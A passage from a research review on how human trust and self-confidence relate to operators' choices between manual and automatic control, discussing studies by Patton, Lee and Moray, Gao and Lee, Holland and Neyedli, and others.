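The delays are also hard to interpret. Kaniarasu and colleagues found that drivers took longest to switch after a warning when the robot had failed early in the run. But the team's original analysis found that drivers took twice as long to leave autonomy when the robot failed in the middle of the run. The new analysis measured delays from the most recent warning and excluded switches made without a warning, so the two analyses may not measure the same reaction.

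Overall, Yanco and colleagues found no direct correlation between trust and how drivers divided control between themselves and the robot. They present this as a difference between robots and other automation, for which they say researchers have always found a correlation. Lee and Moray's weak negative correlations from the pasteurisation plant do not fit that account. The result may instead be due to the experiment's design. The researchers deliberately gave drivers so much to do that they needed the autonomous mode, and drivers who need a mode will use it whether or not they trust it.

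In a follow-up experiment that fits this explanation, the researchers changed the screen so that drivers had a poorer sense of the robot's surroundings. Drivers then used full autonomy more and reported more trust, although they rated the robot's performance lower. Yanco and colleagues suspect that the poor view forced drivers to rely on the robot, and that relying on it for a task that was hard to do by hand raised their trust. If so, mode choice changed trust rather than the other way round.

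### Design decisions that change what a choice means

People can compare two modes properly only if they have tried both. Desai's drivers first completed a practice run in each, half the length of the real course. Chiou and colleagues also required participants to finish a training course within a time limit and without a collision, while coping with both the sensor noise and the picture task, before they could begin the experiment. Without such training, a participant may avoid manual control because she can't yet steer, or automatic control because she doesn't know how to set it up.

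How well the machine works during practice also affects trust. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues varied the reliability of automated advice over 300 trials of a colour-judging task, and found that trust recovered poorly in people who had met unreliable advice early on. Two groups could therefore use equally reliable automation in the main experiment and still choose differently because it had been less reliable for one group during practice. To study reactions to a fault, experimenters should let everyone start with a period of normal operation, as Desai and colleagues did.

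Feedback can change the choice without changing trust. In another of the robot experiments, the screen showed how confident the robot was in its own sensors. Drivers with this display switched more often and divided control better, but their workload increased. Yanco reports in *Designing Robots for Humans* that their trust did not differ from that of drivers without the display. They were responding to information about the robot's current state. If only one group in an experiment has such a display, a difference in switching between the groups is not evidence of a difference in trust.

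The researchers gathered this evidence with a second measure of trust. Every 25 seconds, they asked drivers whether their trust had gone up, gone down or stayed the same, and added up the answers over the run. These answers can be compared with the mode in use at the time, which a questionnaire at the end does not allow. To make room for the question, they removed the temperature and carbon dioxide readings, so the drivers' second task differed from the one in the first experiment.

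The starting mode can determine the score, since an operator who has no preference and never switches scores 100 per cent automatic if the run starts in automatic and zero if it starts in manual. Desai's robot started in neither mode, so drivers had to select one before they could move it. An experimenter who can't avoid a starting mode can assign it at random and check how much it affects the scores.

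Finally, experiments differ in whether switching has a drawback. Desai's drivers could switch as often as they liked. The robot's top speed was about 12 centimetres a second in both modes, and the researchers told the drivers that neither mode carried a benefit or penalty of its own. In Chiou and colleagues' experiment, switching took one press of a button, but each switch set off a spoken message and the alarm that pilots hear when an autopilot disconnects. Even a small nuisance like this may discourage people from switching.

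If changing the pump's mode took two minutes, the dairy operator might well keep using a controller she had begun to doubt, particularly near the end of her shift, when she would have little time left to benefit from the change. Her log would then look the same as that of an operator with no doubts. When switching takes no time, smaller changes in trust show up in the log, but so do switches made out of curiosity or boredom.

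## Do people use the automation they say they trust?

If people choose automatic control because they trust it, those who report more trust should use it more. Researchers can check this by correlating trust ratings with records of use from the same people. Patton and Wickens reviewed these correlations in 2024, after an earlier version of the review appeared in Patton's dissertation.

### How weak is the correlation?

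Patton searched Google Scholar, the journal *Human Factors* and the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society for articles on trust and dependence, compliance or reliance. Patton included only articles that reported both how much people said they trusted the automation and whether they used it or agreed with it. Patton excluded articles that reported only how accurately people did the task, since accuracy doesn't show whether they followed the automation.

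The dissertation gives an average correlation of .15, with individual values from −.23 to .71, although its discussion puts the average at .13. A correlation of .15 means that trust accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in use. If both measures follow a bell curve and we picked two people at random, the one who reported more trust would also use the automation more about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) describes the correlation in the published review as not significant.

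The average combines several kinds of behaviour. Patton lists 25 correlations from ten studies, plus a few for monitoring, which can be grouped by what people did:

| What people did | Correlations | Studies | Range | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed an alarm or a recommendation (compliance) | 10 | 4 | −.22 to .45 | .13 |
| Accepted that all was well (reliance in the narrow sense) | 9 | 5 | .11 to .47 | .21 |
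| Used the automation | 6 | 3 | −.23 to .71 | .07 |
| Looked at the automation | 3 | 2 | −.41 to −.25 | −.31 |

Mode choice belongs in the third row, which has the least evidence. The three studies had 6, 18 and 23 participants, and two of them are the pasteurisation experiments of the 1990s. The review therefore gives good reason to doubt that people who trust automation follow its advice much more than others do, but it includes too little evidence to tell whether they switch automation on more.

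A larger experiment on mode choice found that people do use the automation they say they trust. Drzakowski (2005) had 253 students search X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives, with the option of using an automatic screener. Students who trusted the screener more used it more. Neither their belief in their own ability nor their wish to reduce mental effort had a significant effect. Patton's list does not include this study, whose sample was more than five times as large as the list's three samples combined.

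The 25 correlations are also less independent than they look. Five come from one study, two based on 360 people and three on groups of 120, who may well be the same people. Another study reported its significant correlation with reliance but not the value of a non-significant one with compliance. Patton notes that this omission may have slightly distorted the average.

Even the higher correlations between trust and use leave much of the variation in use unexplained. Pharmer and colleagues had 72 students steer a simulated ship away from collisions, with an aid that recommended the right turn 87.5 per cent of the time. Students' trust in the aid correlated at .45 with how often they followed it. Pharmer and colleagues call this relatively low, because trust did not account for nearly 80 per cent of the variation in compliance. In about 65 per cent of random pairs of students, the more trusting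 student would follow the aid more often. How often a student follows the aid is therefore a poor guide to that student's trust, but .45 is still a sizeable correlation for a single influence on behaviour.

Trust was more closely related to how much people looked at the automation. People who trusted it more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −.31, and Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. But the evidence is slight, since two of the three correlations come from the same 35 drivers and the third from Muir and Moray's six operators. Patton excluded a fourth correlation, of .35, because people had to click to reveal extra information, which takes more effort than a glance. Including it weakens the average to −.14. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention Allocation* (Sato,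 Inman and colleagues, 2023) also describes the evidence on trust and attention as scarce.

### Seventeen army aviators

In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 US Army aviators, who had flown about 2,200 hours on average and had far more experience of automation than most students. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators had to simultaneously monitor a system, handle communications, track a target and manage resources. They could hand any of these subtasks to automation and take it back at any time. The automation was 70 per cent reliable in two of the trials and 90 per cent reliable in the other two.

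Ranes and colleagues called it delegation when an aviator switched the automation on unprompted, and compliance when an aviator did so after an on-screen prompt, which appeared if performance fell below a threshold. They also measured reliance, meaning how long the automation stayed on. Time in automatic alone would not have separated aviators who chose the automation from those who accepted a suggestion to use it.

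The aviators rated their general readiness to trust automation before the trials, and their trust in this automation after each one. Those with more general trust also gave higher ratings after the trials. But neither rating predicted delegation, compliance or reliance.

Delegation depended much more on the subtask. The 17 aviators flew four trials each, and across those 68 trials they delegated resource management in 59 and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators delegated resource management and tracking more often because these subtasks need continuous attention. Whether the aviators followed a prompt depended instead on their workload, which they rated at 20.8 on average when they followed one and 15.9 when they didn't.

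The trust ratings were unlikely to explain these differences between subtasks because the aviators gave one rating per trial for the automation as a whole. An aviator who delegated tracking but handled communications herself had the same trust score for both, even if she trusted the automation with only one of them.

The study's results on trust are consistent with no correlation, but 17 people are also too few to rule out a moderate one. In a simple comparison across 17 people, a correlation has to reach about .48 to be statistically significant, so a study of this size would miss a true correlation of .45 about half the time. The study can detect large effects that recur within the same people, such as the difference between subtasks, because every aviator did all four subtasks four times.

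Aviators who delegated a subtask kept the automation on longer than those who accepted a prompt, and Ranes and colleagues attribute this to the value of being in control. A simpler explanation may be that prompts appeared only after performance had dropped, so aviators who waited for one had less of the five minutes left to use the automation.

### Hands on the wheel, and a choice of rides

*Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* (Petkac, Sato and colleagues, 2025) compared drivers' trust ratings with where they kept their hands in a driving simulator. The analysis covers 25 drivers, who each had eight near-collisions with another car, driven by an experimenter. Every participant's car drove itself in the same way, but the researchers told one group to supervise it throughout, as with Level 2 automation. They told the other group that the car would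 handle everything but might ask them to take over, as with Level 3.

The researchers scored hand position from 1, with both hands off the wheel and at rest, to 5, with at least one hand at the top. Following an earlier study, they took a higher score as a sign of lower trust. The Level 2 group averaged 3.60 and the Level 3 group 2.45, which would mean the Level 2 group trusted the car less. But the groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly on either of two questionnaires.

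Petkac and colleagues conclude that hand position may reveal aspects of trust that questionnaires miss. However, they told the Level 2 group to keep their hands on the wheel and gave the Level 3 group no such instruction. Drivers who followed this instruction would score higher however much they trusted the car, so the difference between the groups is not evidence of a difference in trust.

Comparisons within each group avoid this problem, because everyone in a group had the same instructions. They showed almost no relation between hand position and the ratings. The one significant correlation, −.65 in the Level 3 group, was the opposite of what was expected, since drivers who reported less distrust held the wheel higher. With so few drivers and several comparisons, this result could easily be due to chance. Drivers in both groups moved their hands up slightly as a collision approached, which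 may show falling trust. But a driver who fully expects the automation to work might still get ready to steer.

At the University of Maine, Fink, Brown and colleagues (2025) surveyed 444 people about autonomous vehicles for *Does Trust Even Matter?* and sorted them into groups with high, moderate and low trust. Overall, respondents trusted human rideshare drivers more than autonomous vehicles. The researchers then asked 72 of them, in a laboratory, to choose between a ride in an autonomous vehicle and one with a human driver. Ninety-seven per cent chose the autonomous vehicle, regardless of their trust rating.

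This is good evidence that people will choose automation they don't particularly trust. Fink and colleagues point to curiosity and the immediate circumstances, and suggest that controlled, low-risk settings could help more people accept the vehicles. If participants assumed that a university would not put them in danger, they risked little by choosing the novel option. The result is much weaker evidence about whether trust would matter on an ordinary journey, when the novelty has worn off and people have more at stake.

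### Why the correlation can be low even if trust matters

When almost everybody makes the same choice, no rating can predict it well. Only two of the 72 people in the Maine study (3 per cent) chose the human driver. Even if both were in the low-trust group, which is the strongest support two refusals could give to the idea that trust matters, the correlation between trust group and choice would be only about .21, assuming the three trust groups were equal in size. Experimenters can avoid this by making the options more evenly attractive, for instance by raising the stakes or offering a less reliable machine.

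Random error also weakens correlations. A person who ticks 6 today might tick 5 tomorrow without any change of mind, and a five-minute trial gives only a rough idea of how much she generally uses the automation. The correlation that researchers can expect to observe is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of real variation in the ratings × share of real variation in use)

Suppose the true correlation is .50, and that real differences between people make up 70 per cent of the variation in ratings and 60 per cent of the variation in use. The observed correlation would then be about .32. For it to be only .15, error would have to make up around 70 per cent of the variation in each measure. That much error is possible when a study measures trust with a single question and use with a few minutes of behaviour, but it is a strong assumption to make about every study in the review.

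Ratings and choices may also reflect trust at different moments. Petkac and colleagues asked about trust before and after the whole series of drives, but scored hand positions over about two seconds around each alert. They suggest, but didn't test, that drivers' memories of how they had felt faded before they filled in the questionnaire. Even a driver who remembered perfectly wouldn't know which moment to rate if her trust had risen and fallen several times.

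Trust and use can be negatively correlated across people even when each person uses a machine more as their trust rises, because some people need more trust than others before they use it. The dairy operator may switch to automatic whenever her trust passes 7 out of 10, while a busier colleague does so at 3. If her trust is usually around 6 and her colleague's around 4, she will usually be in manual and her colleague in automatic, although she trusts the machine more. To see the link within each person, researchers have to ask people about their trust repeatedly and compare each answer with what that person does at the time.

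In *Quantifying Calibration*, Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) have designed a game for about 100 players. Puzzle pieces arrive on a conveyor belt, and the player decides what share of them to give to a robot called Otto, which handles 20, 50 or 80 per cent of its pieces in time, depending on the round. Every 20 pieces, the belt stops and the player reports how much she trusts Otto and her own ability. The game adjusts the belt's speed so that each player could sort only 80 per cent of the pieces alone, which gives everyone a reason to delegate some. The researchers will be able to see whether a player who loses trust in Otto also gives it a smaller share.

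### Does trust explain why people use reliable machines more?

When a machine becomes more reliable, people usually trust and use it more. Patton found this pattern consistently in studies that varied reliability. It also held in a study that changed only how reliable people believed the automation to be.

Trust ratings and use of the automation can rise together like this even if they measure different things. An operator who sees a controller run well all morning may rate it more highly and also find fewer reasons to take over. Even if she never formed an attitude to the controller and just took over each time the milk got too cold, she would still use it more when it was more reliable.

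Patton and Wickens found that greater reliability raised trust ratings about twice as fast as it raised dependence. Pharmer and colleagues take this gap to mean that different things influence trust and dependence. But we would also expect a gap if reliability affected dependence only through trust, because people don't always act on their trust. If that were so, and each person's dependence followed their trust as weakly as it does across people (a correlation of .15), dependence would have risen only about a seventh as much as trust. It rose nearly half as much, so either dependence follows trust more closely within one person than across people, or reliability also affects dependence in other ways.

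Researchers test these possibilities with mediation analysis, which divides the effect of reliability on use into a part that runs through trust and a part that doesn't. In an invented example, raising a controller's reliability from 60 to 90 per cent raises its use by 30 percentage points and its trust rating by two points. Among operators with equally reliable controllers, each extra point of trust goes with five more percentage points of use. The part that runs through trust is then 2 × 5 = 10 percentage points. Statisticians call this partial mediation because the other 20 points don't run through trust.

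In *The Role of Trust as a Mediator Between System Characteristics and Response Behaviors*, Chancey had 44 people fly a simulated aircraft while responding to a signalling system that was right 90 or 60 per cent of the time. Trust explained part of the effect of reliability on how often people agreed with the signals, but none of its effect on how quickly they reacted. Chancey warned against defining trust as a behaviour and suggested that other variables might predict responses better.

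*Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey, Bliss and colleagues, 2017) reports a follow-up with 88 people. The researchers proposed that trust affects behaviour only when people face an obvious choice and some risk. An alarm presents such a choice because the person has to decide whether to respond, whereas during silence she can carry on with what she was doing. As they expected, trust helped to explain why people responded less to systems with many false alarms, but not why they relied less on the silence of systems that missed real problems. When the researchers analysed particular aspects of trust, such as people's views of what the system was for, these helped to explain the effect of false alarms only in the group facing high risk.

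If this also applies to controllers, a deliberate switch to automatic should reflect trust better than leaving automatic on, which fits Kohn and colleagues' view of delegation. Trust would also have little influence on choices in experiments where little depends on the outcome. Both conclusions are extrapolations, because Chancey and colleagues did not study people who could turn a system on and off.

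*Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions* (Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, 2020) found clearer evidence that trust affects reliance. Its 32 participants supervised a swarm of drones that recommended whether to collect possible targets. The researchers compared each participant's behavior at different levels of reliability, so the results did not depend on differences in how much trust people need before they accept advice. Trust significantly mediated the effect of reliability on how often participants accepted the recommendations. When the swarm was more reliable, they accepted more good recommendations but also caught fewer bad ones.

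Other studies find changes in behaviour without changes in trust. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), 80 people judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares. After they answered, an automated aid gave its own answer, and they could change theirs. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent for half of the participants and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the rest. The study measured dependence by how often participants switched to the aid's answer when it differed from their own.

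Participants rated their trust every ten trials, and the average rating hardly changed in either group. Yet dependence on the aid tended to rise as it improved and fall as it got worse. The change within each group was too small to be reliable, but the difference between the groups was clear.

People's doubts about their own answers may explain this. A reliable aid contradicts people mostly when they are wrong, and they are probably less sure of those answers. An aid that is right half the time also contradicts many correct answers, which people are more confident about and more likely to keep. Participants could therefore have switched more often to the better aid just because they were less sure of the answers it contradicted, without noticing that the aid had improved.

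Mediation analysis cannot establish whether trust causes use, because the experimenters set the machine's reliability but not people's trust. Anything that affects both trust and use, such as noticing a particular error, can make it look as if one causes the other. Use can also affect trust. Patton cites Sheridan's 1989 suggestion that people come to trust the things they depend on because they want to. Measuring trust before the behaviour would help, but Chancey reports that several studies that accounted for this order did not find mediation.

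### Could the questionnaires be at fault?

A weak correlation between questionnaire answers and behaviour doesn't show which is the worse measure of trust. Patton concludes that researchers should stop using behaviour as a stand-in for trust, whereas Ranes and colleagues, who found no relation, want researchers to rely less on questionnaires and more on behaviour.

Researchers who prefer to measure trust by behaviour have good reasons to doubt questionnaire ratings. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) found that two established trust questionnaires measure different things. Petkac and colleagues, who used both questionnaires, describe them as only weakly related. It's therefore unreasonable to expect a record of when people switch between manual and automatic control to agree closely with either.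 A weak correlation between behaviour and one questionnaire may partly reflect the choice of questionnaire.

*A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (2023) defends using reliance as a stand-in for trust. It acknowledges that the correlation between the two varies widely in strength, but maintains that it is generally positive. It also cites evidence that the correlation is stronger when the automation is more complex and the situation more novel. On this view, ratings record what people think on reflection, while behaviour shows how they act in the moment. A model that predicts what an operator will do next needs behavioural data anyway.

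These arguments show that questionnaires are flawed, but not that mode choice is a good measure of trust. If it were, we would expect it to vary with things that ought to change trust, such as how well the machine works. Ranes and colleagues' aviators used the automation about equally at 70 and 90 per cent reliability. The researchers suggest that both levels may have seemed good enough, which is plausible for people handling four subtasks at once. But if the aviators did trust the more reliable automation more, they didn't use it noticeably more.

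## How does confidence in one's own skill affect the choice?

An operator compares her trust in the controller with her confidence in her own skill, but correlations between trust and use leave out that confidence. Suppose a veteran and a trainee at the dairy both rate their trust in the controller at 6 out of 10. The veteran rates her confidence in running the pump by hand at 8, and the trainee rates hers at 4. If each chooses whichever she rates higher, the veteran will work in manual and the trainee in automatic. Someone judging trust from their logs would wrongly conclude that the trainee trusts the controller more.

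Differences in self-confidence may be one reason why trust and use correlate so weakly. Suppose the difference between trust and self-confidence completely determined how much people used automation, and the two ratings varied equally. If the ratings were independent, trust alone would correlate with use at .71. If people who trusted the machine more also tended to be more confident in themselves, the correlation would be lower. For example, if trust and self-confidence correlated at .50, trust would correlate with use at .50, and random error in the ratings would reduce that further.

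### Lee and Moray's equation

Lee and Moray tested the comparison in 1994 with their simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant by hand. They generally used automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when it didn't.

To predict how much an operator would use a controller on each trial, Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the series of ratings and choices. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, print the equation and explain its terms. In simpler notation, it reads:

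use(t) = φ × use(t−1) + A × [trust(t) − self-confidence(t)] + B × bias + random variation

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| use(t) | How much the operator uses automatic control on trial t |
| φ × use(t−1) | The part that carries over from the previous trial. The closer φ is to 1, the more she keeps doing what she did before |
| A × [trust(t) − self-confidence(t)] | The effect of comparing the controller with herself. A is the immediate change in use when the difference rises by one point |
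| B × bias | Her general leaning towards or against automation, which stays the same from trial to trial |
| Random variation | Anything else that happens to affect her use on that trial |

Lee and Moray's models went back only one trial because, as Raeth and Reising explain, including earlier trials did not improve the fit. A change can still affect use for many trials, since use in each trial depends partly on use in the trial before.

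In an invented example without random variation, an operator's use of automatic control is 0.7 × previous use + 0.03 × (trust minus self-confidence) + 0.15, where 0.15 is her bias. While her trust exceeds her self-confidence by 3 points, her use settles at 80 per cent. Then the controller starts to fail, and the difference drops to −3 and stays there. Her use falls gradually towards 20 per cent, covering 30 per cent of the remaining distance on each trial.

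| Trial | Time in automatic | Actual difference | Difference a researcher would infer if use had already settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drop | 80% | +3 | +3 |
| 1 after | 62% | −3 | +1.2 |
| 2 after | 49% | −3 | −0.1 |
| 3 after | 41% | −3 | −0.9 |
| Eventually | 20% | −3 | −3 |

A researcher who observed only the first trial after the drop would conclude that the operator still trusted the controller more than she trusted herself. If the operator's self-confidence hadn't changed, the researcher would overstate her trust in the controller by 4.2 points.

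Bias can similarly mislead researchers who compare operators. An operator with the same difference of +3 but a bias of 0.05 instead of 0.15 would settle at 47 per cent automatic. She would use the controller much less than her colleague, even though she compared it with herself in the same way.

According to Lee's 1992 dissertation, which reports these experiments, the model accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in use, depending on the controller. It also described operators' choices in a further experiment with different faults, where the biases estimated from those choices matched the operators' general attitudes to automation. This match gives some reason to interpret the biases as attitudes, because a constant fitted separately to each person could otherwise reflect many other things.

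The percentages don't show how much the comparison between trust and self-confidence contributed, because previous use and bias also help predict use. In the first replication of Muir and Moray's experiment, six of the nine operators never changed mode, so previous use alone would have predicted their choices perfectly. To find out what the comparison adds, researchers have to check how much worse the equation fits without it.

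People may also differ in how much weight they give to the difference between trust and self-confidence. To predict how much work a fighter pilot would hand to a decision aid, Raeth and Reising gave a simulated experienced pilot weights of 0.80 for trust minus self-confidence and 0.10 for bias, and a simulated inexperienced pilot weights of 0.33 and 0.57. In a scenario where the aid failed twice, the experienced pilot left 29 per cent of the work to automation during the first failure and 14 per cent during the second, while the inexperienced pilot left 41 and 34 per cent.

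These figures come from the weights and other assumptions, not from real pilots. For example, Raeth and Reising set self-confidence at 100 minus the percentage of danger, so more danger always meant less self-confidence. They acknowledge that danger may make some pilots more confident. Still, the simulation illustrates how two people could watch the same machine fail and respond quite differently.

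### Why people stay in a mode after their beliefs have changed

Operators tend to spend a whole trial in one mode, whereas the equation treats their use of automation as changing smoothly. Lee and Moray found that an S-shaped curve described operators' choices better than a straight line, because use rose steeply around the point where trust exceeded self-confidence. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, proposed a process that could produce this pattern.

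Gao and Lee started from decision field theory, which Busemeyer and Townsend published in 1993. In this theory, a person's attention moves between the possible outcomes of a choice, and each moment of attention adds to her preference for one option or the other. She decides when the preference crosses a threshold. The theory described single decisions, and Gao and Lee extended it to a series of decisions in which each choice affects what the operator can observe next.

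In their model, the operator holds a belief about how capable the controller is. When she can observe the controller, her belief moves part of the way towards its true capability, and it moves further if the display is clear. Her trust then moves towards her belief:

trust(n) = (1 − s) × trust(n−1) + s × belief about the controller(n) + random variation

The number s, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly trust follows belief. If s is 1, trust matches the latest belief apart from random variation, and if s is 0, new beliefs have no effect on trust. Self-confidence follows the operator's belief about her own manual control in the same way. Her preference for automatic control is her trust minus her self-confidence. She switches to automatic only when this preference rises above the threshold, and to manual only when it falls below the negative of the threshold. In between, she stays in her current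 mode.

Gao and Lee set s at 0.5 and the threshold at 0.27. Suppose an operator in automatic has a preference of +0.4 when the controller deteriorates, and she now believes her own control is better by 0.4. Ignoring random variation, her preference falls to 0 at the next step, then to −0.2, and then to −0.3, when she switches. She has stayed in automatic for two steps while believing she could do better by hand. If she believed she was better by only 0.2, her preference would level off at −0.2 and she would never switch. Random variation would probably push her across the threshold eventually, but a researcher could not infer from the timing of that switch when her beliefs had changed.

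The threshold also means that two operators with the same trust and self-confidence can be in different modes. If both have a preference of zero, each stays in the mode they were already using, which reflects what they preferred earlier.

Gao and Lee compared the model with the choices of 24 people in an experiment Katrina See reported in 2002. Participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for 38 four-minute trials over three days. Some heard a continuous sound that reflected the state of the plant, and the others heard meaningless noise. Faults affected automatic control in some trials and manual control in others, and grew larger over ten trials. Every trial started in automatic, but participants could switch at any time.

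With 100 simulated operators, the model accounted for 74 to 79 per cent of the variation in how participants divided their time between the modes. Gao and Lee chose the model's parameter values partly by searching for a good fit to the same data, so these percentages show how well the model fits those data, and it might fit data from a new experiment less well.

Gao and Lee also changed one parameter at a time to see how the fit suffered, using the condition in which the model reached 79 per cent:

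| Change to the model | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| No threshold, so that any preference leads to a switch | 6% |
| A much higher threshold | 4% |
| Trust and self-confidence follow beliefs at once | 77% |
| Beliefs follow observed capability at once | 80% |
| Trust and self-confidence ignore beliefs | 38% |

These figures support the threshold much more strongly than they support slow changes in trust. Without a threshold, the simulated operators kept switching modes within a trial, whereas the real participants mostly spent either all or none of each trial in automatic mode. But when Gao and Lee made trust follow beliefs immediately, or beliefs follow capability immediately, the fit hardly changed. They didn't report removing both delays together, or adjusting the other parameters to compensate for a missing threshold.

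The threshold describes people's reluctance to switch but doesn't explain it. Gao and Lee associate a high threshold with important, complex or risky decisions, which people deliberate over for longer. Effort or habit could also raise the threshold. Forgetting to switch is a less likely explanation for the participants who worked in manual, because each trial began in automatic and they had to switch every time.

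Even with a threshold, average use across operators changes gradually, because random variation pushes some operators over it sooner than others. Gao and Lee fitted an S-shaped curve to their simulated results. On this curve, an operator whose trust and self-confidence are equal has about a 61 per cent chance of using automatic control. The chance rises to 88 per cent when trust is 0.3 higher than self-confidence and falls to 25 per cent when it is 0.3 lower. It is above half when the two are equal because Gao and Lee gave their simulated operators an initial bias towards automatic control, a bias they had seen in the participants.

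### How experience changes self-confidence

An operator can usually judge her skill at manual control only while she is using it. In Gao and Lee's model, her belief about her own capability drifts back towards its starting value whenever the plant is in automatic. A trainee who starts with little confidence and hands the pump over to the automatic controller will therefore get no evidence that she could manage it herself. She may leave the controller on for months, and a researcher might mistake this for strong trust.

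Taking over from a faulty controller can instead raise self-confidence. Six of See's participants, who had the meaningful sound to help them, met faults in manual control before faults in automatic control. Their self-confidence dropped slightly during the manual faults but rose considerably when they used manual control to deal with the automatic ones. A controller fault can thus make manual control more attractive both by lowering trust in the controller and by giving operators practice that raises their self-confidence. After a repair, an operator may stay in manual because she has become more confident, even if she trusts the controller as much as before the fault.

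Operators don't always switch to automatic control when their own control gets worse. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, looked at what people did before severe accidents in a simulated plant. Very few operators switched to automatic when disturbances affected manual control, and the others continued by hand even when this led to a catastrophic failure. Operators did switch to manual when faults made automatic control impossible.

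This could have happened without overconfidence or a strong bias towards manual control, because the two situations were not equivalent. When automatic control became impossible, operators had little choice but to take over, whereas those struggling in manual could keep trying. Those in manual may also have blamed the plant for the disturbance and expected the controller to do no better. Their self-confidence could then have fallen without making automatic control more attractive, because their trust in it would have fallen too.

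Whether a fault affects trust, self-confidence or both depends partly on whether operators hold the automation or themselves responsible. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* summarises work by Moray and his colleagues, including an experiment on managing faults in time-critical tasks (Moray, Inagaki and Itoh, 2000). The system's reliability strongly affected trust. It affected self-confidence only in some cases, depending on how easily operators could tell their own effect on the system's performance from the automation's. Trust fell when the automation gave false diagnoses, or seemed to, and self-confidence fell when operators experienced accidents.

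These different causes are the best reason to treat trust and self-confidence as separate attitudes. If both rose and fell for the same reasons, a researcher would learn little by measuring both. In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, the same three researchers, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), had also studied automation that changes its own level and can make decisions when time is short. They collected trust ratings because it was unclear whether people would accept such a system. Ratings are especially useful there because the log includes mode changes made by the machine as well as those made by the operator.

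In the experiments by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, automation faults lowered self-confidence along with trust, and both recovered during fault-free operation. Suppose a fault lowers an operator's trust from 8 to 5 and her self-confidence from 6 to 4. The difference shrinks only from +2 to +1, so she may well leave the controller on. If she does, her log would contain no sign of a reaction to the fault, even though her trust had dropped by 3 points.

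In a 2003 experiment on route planning, de Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis had participants stake credits on routes that they either planned themselves or left to an automatic planner. The researchers varied how often each mode made errors. Participants trusted the automatic planner less when it made more errors, and they lost self-confidence when manual planning produced more errors, though this effect was smaller. The difference between their trust and self-confidence ratings strongly predicted which mode they chose.

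This is stronger evidence than a correlation between ratings and choices alone, because the experimenters controlled the errors that people responded to. It still doesn't prove that self-confidence caused the choices. Errors in manual planning also lost participants credits, so they could have avoided whichever mode had recently lost them more, without considering their own skill.

De Vries and his colleagues also found that people tended to trust their own ability more than the automatic planner's. See's participants, by contrast, tended to prefer automatic control. This may be because people have more experience planning routes than running a juice plant, or because See's plant started every trial in automatic. A bias in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to what people will prefer in another.

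### When people receive advice instead of handing over control

If people choose by comparing the machine with themselves, self-confidence should also affect whether they follow a machine's advice. Wiczorek and Meyer tested this in a 2019 study of decision automation. Participants had to detect signals with the help of an alarm system that was either better or worse at the task than they were. Only some received feedback on their performance.

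In Wiczorek and Meyer's study, participants who trusted the system more relied on it more and detected signals more accurately with its help. Their confidence in their own performance affected neither reliance nor accuracy. Participants' self-confidence was about as high as their trust in the better system, even though that system outperformed them, and they relied on it less than they should have. The researchers had expected feedback to correct this by raising trust or lowering self-confidence, but it did not have those effects.

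Drzakowski likewise found that self-confidence had no significant effect on how much students used the luggage screener. The students could choose whether to use it, so the lack of an effect isn't limited to aids that are always on. Patton, however, found that people used automation more when they trusted it more and had less self-confidence.

One possible reason for the disagreement is that a general rating of self-confidence misses doubts about individual decisions. A participant may be confident in her ability overall but unsure about one faint signal, and follow the alarm only in that case. Her rating would then be a poor predictor of how often she relied on the system, even though her confidence in each answer affected every decision. An operator who chooses a mode for a whole trial has to judge her ability more generally, so a general rating may predict that choice better. Researchers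 could check this by asking participants how confident they are in each answer before the advice appears.

*The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025) examined whether people adjust their ratings of both trust and self-confidence when they can see how well they and the machine are doing. Eighty participants did the colour-judging task from the researchers' earlier experiments. Over six blocks, the reliability of the automated recommendations again rose from 50 to 100 per cent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the other. This time, participants learned the true answer after every trial. The researchers paid them according to their accuracy.

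Every ten trials, participants rated how far they could trust the system and how confident they were in their ability to do the task. Neither rating changed reliably across the blocks. Participants who began with reliable recommendations trusted the system more throughout than the other group did, even when it had become no better than a coin toss. Self-confidence was similar in the two groups.

Holland and Neyedli suggest that feedback stabilised trust, because trust had fallen in both groups of an earlier experiment without feedback. But the new experiment had no group without feedback, so other differences between the experiments could also explain the difference in trust. Feedback didn't make people's trust follow the system's reliability.

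Performance rose and fell with reliability, which Holland and Neyedli interpret as a sign that people kept relying on the system. But this doesn't show that people relied on the recommendations more as the recommendations improved. A participant who followed every recommendation would score about 50 per cent in the least reliable block and 100 per cent in the most reliable one without changing her behaviour. Performance followed reliability more closely in the group that started with reliable recommendations, which is consistent with these participants following the system more often.

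The self-confidence ratings may also have stayed flat simply because some participants rated how well they did with help. Participants rated their ability "to perform the task", and they always performed it with a recommendation on the screen. To compare trust with self-confidence, a researcher needs to ask people how well they think they would do without the machine.

### The problem with subtracting one rating from the other

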